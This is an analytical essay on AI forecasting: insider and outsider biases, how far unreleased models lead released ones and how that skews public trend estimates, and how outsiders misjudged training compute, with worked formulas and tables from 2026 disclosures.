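Eric Schmidt, who ran Google until 2011, uses the name "San Francisco Consensus" for the belief that AI will change every part of human life within a few years. He shares it, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he expected AI to be learning on its own within four years. If a thousand people in one city believe this because they all accept the same few premises, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Coworkers also make it harder to dissent. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that once one company had admitted to problems with bigger models, the others found it much easier to do the same, which suggests staff at several companies had doubts earlier and kept quiet.

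Shared confidence can also make insiders overlook outside work. A reader of Shlegeris's post suggested that employees who are sure they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have often known about a startup but dismissed it as irrelevant.

If pay, self-selection and office opinion strongly affected ordinary staff, the effect should appear in surveys, but so far it mostly hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and compared each group's answers with each other group's on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. It found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so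 the result is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did recruit from the organizations that build frontier models. They also found that groups differed little compared with the disagreement within each group. The median employee of an AI company expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, the same as the median economist. This counts against the view that lab staff are all carried away by hype, and equally against the view that they have seen something that should transform economic forecasts. The executives who make headlines may be unrepresentative of the people who work for them.

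### Reasons to play progress down

Some incentives push insiders towards understatement. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of Ilya Sutskever, who had reason to talk up bigger models while OpenAI was raising money. By late 2024 he was running Safe Superintelligence and saying that the age of scaling had given way to an age of discovery. TIME pointed out that his startup had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it would benefit if scale stopped mattering.

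Companies may also want to hide a promising method from competitors, avoid alarming regulators or keep the public on their side. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* reports that in May 2026 Altman admitted he might have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but predictions of mass unemployment had also become a liability. Anthropic's risk report is a clearer case, because the public version was worded more confidently than the private one in concluding that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research.

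*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on when computers might have conscious experiences, suggests that social or professional pressure may also stop some individuals from admitting to short timelines. That pressure is probably weaker at an AI company than in a university department, which may explain part of the difference between the timelines reported by people in each.

Outsiders have interests too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told TIME in 2024 that progress seemed "stuck", had been warning since 2022 that AI would hit a wall and had written several books on the subject. The essay by Narayanan and colleagues appeared under an advertisement for their book, *AI Snake Oil*. Outsiders are also self-selected. In February 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2033, but 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's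 forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Even a superforecaster with no stake in the industry may want to protect a reputation for sober predictions.

Temperament and company opinion influence insiders' forecasts most when they look several years ahead, so outsiders have the strongest claim to equal weight on those forecasts. A minister could ask an engineer at an AI developer to separate what they have seen a model do from what they expect to happen next, and treat only the expectations as one opinion among many.

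## How far unreleased models run ahead, and how that skews forecasts

The further the engineer's unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, the more a minister could learn from that private conversation. Companies seldom say when a model first existed, so outsiders work out the dates from system cards, charts and remarks made long afterwards. These are the main cases for which at least some dates are public.

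| Model | Existed inside the company | Public could see results | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 | November 2023 at the latest, as "Q*" | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model | Summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | Not for months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (first internal use) | April 7, 2026 | No general release |
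| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 15, 2026 at the latest | August 2026 | No release planned |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Before October 6, 2026 | October 6, 2026 | Not at the time |
| Claude research model behind the Riemann proof | Before November 20, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | No date known |
| OpenAI's November internal model | November 2026 | November 22, 2026 (loss only) | Not by December 5, 2026 |
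| Three Anthropic internal models | August, September and November 2026 | December 4, 2026 | Not by December 5, 2026 |

Buck Shlegeris's internal dates for GPT-4 and o1 imply leads of about seven and ten months, but he starts counting at a different stage for each model. He counts GPT-4 from the end of pretraining, when it could not yet do much of what it could do at release. He counts o1 from November 2023, because an OpenAI project called Q* existed by then. Q* may have been far short of the finished o1, so ten months probably overstates how long OpenAI's staff had a model that good. However, they had known that the method worked since the RLSlow results of mid-2023.

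Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives unusually exact dates. Staff began using an early version on February 24, and the card is dated April 7, six weeks later. Shlegeris had put the delay at one month. Six weeks is a minimum, because some staff already knew from early signs during training that the model was special. Those signs suggested such strong general abilities that Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Counting from the end of pretraining, as Shlegeris did for GPT-4, would give a longer lead.

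Nobody outside the developers can calculate a lead for the models behind the major mathematical results of autumn 2026, because the dates of the results show only that the models existed by then. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reported that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, which were by an unreleased model, on October 6. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) covers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which a mathematician at Anthropic released on November 20.

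OpenAI may have released a relative of its mathematics model fairly soon after demonstrating the model's ability in October. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) cites Pachocki's article as giving a loss of about 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But two models with the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning, so Astra may not have the mathematical ability that OpenAI demonstrated.

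### News without access

Unlike a programmer, who needs the model itself, a forecaster mainly needs to know that a model exists and what it can do. The public learned what GPT-4 and o1 could do on the day each was released. In 2025, however, OpenAI announced its Mathematical Olympiad result but held the model back, as AI Frontiers noted. A forecaster who read the announcement could immediately update a prediction about AI and mathematics.

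A company's announcements are weaker evidence than access to its model, because the company chooses which results to publish and outsiders can't try their own questions. Even a public release may not show outsiders everything a model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. The safeguards passed requests that looked like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which staff had been using since February. As Anthropic intended, the release did almost nothing to close the gap between insiders and the public in hacking.

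The safeguards also interfered with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it fell back to the older model every time. Testers who thought they were measuring the newest public model were partly measuring its predecessor. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models.

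*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June, points out that outsiders could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. The writer expected public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and the lag to grow, mostly because governments would get more involved in release decisions. The writer also saw perhaps a 10 percent chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that anyone could buy. A reader replied that companies could hardly keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models.

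Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, announced that Fable 5.2 was available to all users, again with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer restrictions.

### The lead in autumn 2026

On December 4, Kaplan published figures that let outsiders track, month by month, how far Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its released ones. He charted the released models alongside three unreleased ones, giving each model's pretraining loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. With the numbers that 机器之心 took from the charts, we can compare each unreleased model with the best model Anthropic had released by the same month.

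| Month (2026) | Best released model | Its score | Internal model's score | Gap in score | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 | 0.012 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 | 0.012 |

Kaplan confirmed that the November model, which has the lowest loss, is the strongest one Anthropic is using internally. One way to measure Anthropic's lead in months is to find how long before Fable 5.2's release it first had an equally good model. Fable 5.2's score falls between those of the August and September internal models, which puts the lead at about two months. Measured by loss, the lead was three months, since the August model's loss of 0.238 was almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237. Both results are close to Shlegeris's 2.5 months. By early December the lead was about a month longer, because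 Anthropic had released nothing better since Fable 5.2.

A general index can understate an unreleased model's lead in the work its developer cares about most. Anthropic's August risk report described "Model 2", which the company kept for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the document. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately didn't give Model 2 a wide range of general skills because it had a narrower purpose.

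OpenAI's chart includes one unreleased model, from November 2026. Its loss is 0.732, which is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out when they fitted their two trend lines, but the lines can be used to estimate its lead in months. OpenAI's released models would need about 2.2 months to lower their loss by another 0.029 at the pace since February 2026, compared with about 16 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025.

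Both charts have weaknesses as measures of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, although almost three years separated them, and that the steep fall began only with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little text to test the models on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for that.

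A bigger problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI had o1 or something close to it in-house while the public had GPT-4o, but a chart of pretraining loss would have shown no lead.

### How far the public estimate falls short

Converting a lead in months into an error in capability requires a doubling time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

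Let d be the doubling time and L the internal lead, both in months, and let H(t) be the time horizon of the best internal model at time t. If growth is steady, then

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d).

The public sees the level that the company had reached L months earlier. Call this P(t):

P(t) = H(t − L) = H(t) ÷ 2^(L/d).

The public estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a doubling time (d) of 3.6 months, a lead (L) of 2.5 months gives a factor of about 1.6. GPT-4's seven-month lead and o1's ten-month lead would give factors of about 3.9 and 6.9 today. If the best public model can handle 27-hour tasks, a company with a 2.5-month lead has a model that can handle tasks of about 44 hours. With a ten-month lead, its model could handle tasks of about 185 hours.

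The longer leads hid less progress than they would today, because AI was improving more slowly. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, a seven-month lead hides about a twofold increase in time horizon, and a ten-month lead about a threefold increase. If a company kept a model secret today for as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret, the public would be almost twice as far behind as it was then.

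The error in a forecast of a date is simpler to calculate, because it is just L. Suppose someone asks when AI will manage 100-hour tasks. Going from 27 hours to 100 takes about 1.9 doublings, or nearly seven months, so the public trend points to June 2027. A company with a lead of 2.5 months would get there around the beginning of April.

OpenAI's loss figures give a similar example. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 pace, someone who knew only Astra's loss would expect OpenAI to reach 0.70 in April 2027, while someone who knew the internal model's loss would expect it in early February. OpenAI's staff could make the second forecast before anyone outside the company could make either.

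These factors apply to time horizons on tasks that a computer can check, not to general usefulness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An internal model with a 60 percent longer time horizon might be hardly any better at such work.

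A lead of 2.5 months is also small compared with the uncertainty about any single model. Cotra gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress, which is longer than any lead in the table of cases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, or about 1.2 months of progress. But random errors partly cancel out across many models, whereas the internal lead makes every public estimate too low.

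### When the lead changes

A forecaster who wants to extend a trend cares more about its slope than its level. Taking logarithms of the formula for P(t) gives

log₂ P(t) = log₂ H(0) + (t − L)/d.

If the lead L is constant, the public line is parallel to the internal one but lower, so an outsider who measures the doubling time d from public models will get the right answer. If the lead grows by r months every month, the slope of the public line becomes (1 − r)/d instead of 1/d.

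If the lead of a company's unreleased models over its public ones falls from 10 months to 2.5 over two years, the public sees 24 months of new progress plus 7.5 months of backlog. Progress looks 31 percent faster than it is, and a true doubling time of 3.6 months looks like 2.7. If the lead instead grows by six months over a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year. Progress looks half as fast as it is, and the same true doubling time looks like 7.2 months.

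The lead of unreleased models may have fallen in a similar way after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and public progress did speed up around then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and also mentions a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. For a falling lead alone to make progress look 90 percent faster over two years, the lead would have to shrink by almost 22 months. No known lead was that long, so most of that acceleration must have been real. To make progress look 40 percent faster, the lead would have to shrink by about 10 months, roughly o1's whole lead. Releasing a backlog could therefore account for a good part of METR's figure, although Epoch AI's own explanation, the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, fits both accelerations.

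In the second half of 2026, the lead of internal models over released ones seems to have grown, at least at Anthropic. Between August and November, its best released model gained 4.8 points on the capabilities index, less than half the 10.5 points gained by its best charted internal model. An outsider who extrapolated from Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would have badly underestimated Anthropic's internal progress.

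This evidence comes from three internal models at one company, and the lead hardly changed when measured by loss, which fell by 0.011 for the released models and by 0.013 for the internal ones. The August internal model may explain why the scores and the loss figures differ. It had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, perhaps because Anthropic had not yet done as much reinforcement learning on it. If so, some of the apparent growth in the lead comes from comparing an unfinished model in August with a more finished one in November. OpenAI has published the loss of only one internal model, which is not enough to tell whether its lead is growing.

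In 2026, Anthropic's lead grew in the spring, while staff had Mythos Preview and the public did not, shrank over the summer as the Fable models came out, and then grew again. The lead grows by one day for each day without a release and drops when the company releases something better. A public trend that ends the day before a major release will therefore look slower than one that ends the day after. Comparing one release with another, as the August and November figures do, avoids most of this distortion.

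The growing lead distorts trends less when they cover longer periods. At the internal pace of 3.5 points a month, the gap in Anthropic's scores widened by about 1.6 months of progress between August and November. If the lead had been steady before that, a trend fitted to 20 months of public data would be about 8 percent too slow, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of 3.3. Forecasters who use METR's long trend can therefore almost ignore the recent growth in the lead, but it matters for those who rely on the last three months of releases.

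The 3.6-month figure can't serve as an independent check, however, because METR measures it mostly on public models. Outsiders can calculate only (1 − r)/d from public data, and many pairs of r and d give the same result. If the lead had been growing by half a month every month throughout METR's data (r = 0.5), the true doubling time d would be 1.8 months, and a lead of 2.5 months would put internal models ahead by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.6. That case is extreme, because the lead would have grown by 10 months over 20 months of data, while the autumn figures from both companies suggest a total lead of only two or three months. But an outsider needs dated results from internal models, like those Kaplan published, to rule it out.

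If progress is speeding up, even a constant lead makes it look slower than it is, because the public sees an earlier, slower part of the curve. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but they dated the models by their release, so the change must have come earlier inside the company.

*Model access for third-parties* uses a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much more a fixed lag would matter as progress speeds up. In the modeled scenario, a three-month lag matters little in June 2028, when the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast and the best AI from three months earlier makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the two figures are 84 and nine. According to the post, this comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage for outsiders, because they mostly do work that AI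 speeds up less than software research. The scenario is also far more speculative than anything in Kaplan's chart.

The lead could also shrink, and public releases would then make internal progress look faster than it is. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If the company keeps releasing the models it already has, the lead will shrink by up to a month and a half. Outsiders may then see impressive releases while internal progress has slowed, and conclude that the delay had no effect.

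### Questions that resolve on public results

Forecasting tournaments need questions that a judge can settle, so most of their questions about AI depend on published results. In a typical example from January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best measured model, Opus 4.5, was then at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had recently sped up. By March 5, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth she had expected for the year apparently happened within seven weeks.

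Anthropic very probably already had Opus 4.6 internally when she made the forecast. An employee who had used it could have told her that 24 hours was too cautious, or at least that progress would be fast in the first few months of the year. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original median, but METR had switched to a harder set of tasks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

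An insider can do badly on the same kind of question by forgetting about the delay before release. Someone who has watched an internal model complete 44-hour tasks might answer "44 hours". If the company doesn't release the model before the deadline, an outsider who answers "27" will score better, despite having a less accurate picture of what AI can do. Delays in testing add to the effect. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers public frontier models, measurements may come some time after release, and METR may skip some models entirely.

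How much the lead matters depends on how a question is worded. A question about when AI will prove a famous conjecture resolves when a company announces the proof, even if nobody outside the company can use the model. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, and the panel must agree that it qualifies. A company could privately use a system with the required capabilities for a year while the question stayed open.

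Release dates are suitable for forecasting the effect of AI on office jobs, since most employers can't replace anyone with a model they can't buy. But they are too late for forecasting whether AI will run most AI research by the end of 2027, because that could happen entirely inside a company. If unreleased models are still about 2.5 months ahead of released ones by then, a superforecaster who works from the public trend should give the estimate for the end of 2027 that they would otherwise have given for the middle of March 2028.

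## What outsiders get wrong about computing power

Forecasters who extend a public trend to the end of 2027 have to decide whether anything will interrupt it, and many expect a shortage of computing power to do so. Outsiders have become fairly good at estimating how much computing power each company has, but they are much worse at estimating how much goes into any one model. In December 2026, Anthropic told them that their figures for Claude had usually been too high.

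### Counting a company's chips

The research group Epoch AI explains its estimates step by step in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It measures capacity in H100 equivalents. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a chip rated at half that speed counts as half an H100.

To estimate how much computing power each AI developer has, Epoch AI starts with chip sales. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI then estimates who owns the chips. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world total and Meta a tenth. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, while Google rents out many of its own and uses others for things like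 recommendations. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's total.

For companies that rent computing power, Epoch AI estimates the amount from electricity use or spending. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new power went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, then divides that power by what each type of chip draws in a server. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval allows for a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's figure included cooling and other overheads. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bill came to 1.64 million. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

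Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. The main evidence for the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widens its error bars because a rival wrote the memo, and checks the figure against data centres. An Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100 equivalents, which is consistent with Anthropic having more than a million in total.

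For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had only press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing that year and $6.8 billion the next. It drew a growth curve through both totals to estimate how fast Anthropic was spending at the turn of the year, which came to $3.58 billion a year. It put the price of an H100 equivalent at $1.95 an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100 equivalents.

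The 90 percent interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, so the true number could easily be a third lower or 40 percent higher.

This method can produce large errors if prices change. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 and for its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. At the 2024 price, $15 billion would rent about 880,000 H100 equivalents for a year. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

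### Working back from the finished model

Outsiders can infer little about a company's training runs from how many chips it has. Suppose a company has a million H100 equivalents, trains in 16-bit arithmetic (which runs at half the 8-bit speed) and gets 40 percent of the theoretical speed. It could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Nobody would devote every chip to one run, but a company that size could still train a model using many times that number of operations. Whether it does depends on how much of its computing power it uses for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

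Outsiders therefore also work backwards from the finished model. Larger models cost more to run, so the price that customers pay, less a guess at the profit margin, suggests how many active parameters a model has. These are the internal numbers that it uses in processing each token, or piece of text. Speed is another clue, because chips have to read those parameters from memory to produce text, and a fast model is therefore probably a small one. The forecaster then guesses how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so

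training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. His figures included 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Forecasters can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark score. They plot scores against compute for models whose compute is public, then read off the compute that matches the model's score. This overestimates compute when training methods improve, because it treats the gains as the result of extra compute. As with GPT-4o and o1, pretraining loss hardly differed between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, yet their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心.

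Many forecasters also relied on the trend in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which found in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. By May 2026, Epoch AI was warning that it had only limited data on closed models since early 2025. Forecasters who kept extending the trend were assuming that companies with more chips would keep putting proportionately more compute into each model.

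### The correction of December 4

Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models of 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier forward. Many had used considerably less. McCandlish added that people outside the company generally overestimated its training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figures included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

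Nesov revised his estimate in a reply to backslashN. He now guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old figure. To reconcile a smaller model with the same prices, he assumed that Anthropic uses about 40 percent of its chips' capacity when serving customers, instead of 60 to 70 percent. Outsiders can't observe that percentage, and he could not have determined from prices alone which estimate was right.

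He also lowered his forecast for the large pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. He had expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. That is again a quarter as many operations, but chip time falls by less because 16-bit operations take longer.

Anthropic's correction covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26. If so, outsiders may have been roughly right about the strongest models and wrong about the next tier. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that the company can't see their data. Outsiders therefore have little reason to also divide their estimates for OpenAI or Google by four.

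Anthropic had a policy reason to publish, because it was arguing that the 10^26 threshold in some AI laws misses capable models and should be 10^25. But by McCandlish's account the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and publishing the information puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Both points make it less likely that he was slanting the facts in the company's favor.

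### How the error distorts a forecast

Forecasters often explain progress by splitting it into more training compute and better methods, which they call algorithmic progress. To put both on one scale they use effective compute, the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. Then, for any one year,

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain from better methods.

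If the growth in effective compute is known, overestimating the growth in training compute means underestimating the gain from better methods by the same factor. Suppose that effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and that a leading model at the start of 2024 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An outsider believes that a leading model two years later took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, when it really took 10^26. The fourfold error matches Nesov's correction, but the other numbers are invented.

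| | Outsider's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, start of 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training compute, start of 2026 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Yearly gain from better methods | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Effective compute after two years with no growth in training compute | 36-fold | 144-fold |

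Suppose an outsider thinks compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 6x, when the actual rates are 2x and 12x. The mistake does no harm while both trends continue, because effective compute grows 24x a year either way. But once training runs stop growing, the outsider expects it to take about three and a half years to repeat the progress of the previous two, when it actually takes a little over two and a half. In general, someone who overestimates yearly compute growth by a factor of k in this way will underestimate effective compute by a factor of k^T after T years without compute growth.

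Outsiders who overestimated compute would have misjudged the split between compute and algorithmic progress only if they also got the growth rate of compute wrong. If they had overestimated the compute used for every Claude model since 2023 by a factor of four, they would still have had the right growth rate and the right split. Anthropic's statement covers only 2026, so it doesn't prove that the growth rate was wrong. But Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests that forecasters who attributed most of that growth to compute had the split wrong.

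Epoch AI expects compute growth at the leading companies to slow within a few years unless the whole industry adds compute faster. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power each year through 2025, while the world's supply tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute, and both kept quadrupling theirs while the supply kept tripling, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the supply. Epoch AI did not predict that progress would then stall, and the December correction gives forecasters another reason not to predict it.

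However, a limit on the size of training runs would have very different effects from a shortage of chips. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even with no restrictions on its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. With fewer chips, they could run fewer experiments, and better methods would arrive more slowly. If the shortage halved the number of doublings a year in algorithmic progress, the true yearly gain in the example would fall from 12-fold to about 3.5-fold, and the outsider's estimate from sixfold to about 2.4-fold. The correction still makes the forecast more optimistic, but a shortage would slow progress far more than the table suggests.

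Some methods also work well only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose the extra gains such techniques bring at larger scales. Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and he thinks this loss matters little if they do. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

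### Contracts in a securities filing

Outsiders used to learn about compute plans mainly from announcements and leaks. In April, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips from 2027 but gave no exact amount. When the company applied to sell shares to the public in October, it had to tell investors about its obligations. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company had about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs.

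A company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. In May, Epoch AI had repeated reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. According to the filing, the total for the first half was $8.9 billion. The outside estimate of about $9 billion was almost exactly right, which makes outsiders' mistake about training runs more striking.

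Forecasters can learn a good deal about 2027 and later from the contracts, but growth depends on how Anthropic spreads the $800 billion over time. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of just under $40 billion. It had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Spread evenly over ten years, the contracts would come to $80 billion a year, only about twice the current rate. Over five years, they would come to $160 billion a year, about four times the current rate, which Anthropic would reach in a single year if its spending kept growing at the recent pace.

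Anthropic also needs the money to pay for its contracts. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, less than 8 percent of the contracts' value. The rest would have to come from customers, lenders and later investors. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

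Spending can also grow faster than computing power. The research firm Sacra calculates from Anthropic's results that the company's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the cost of compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the drop mostly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A forecaster who used long-term prices to convert all of the spending into chips would overestimate the number of chips.

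Outsiders learn less from filings when a developer is part of a larger company. Google's parent has published accounts for years, yet Epoch AI still can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

### How companies divide their compute

The filing also showed that most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to research and development and, by Downing's account, less than a third went to serving customers. An outsider who inferred Anthropic's research effort from its sales would have missed most of what it was doing with its chips.

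In September, Anthropic published a more detailed breakdown of its research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12 percent. If research took two thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, which is only a guess, safety work used about 4 percent of the total.

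One week of data is weak evidence of a trend, since a single large training run could change the shares. The company expected the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down. But it chose to report compute partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

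In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that companies publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and who ran it. The log would also link to the code and data for research jobs, and record the model and the amount of text for jobs serving customers.

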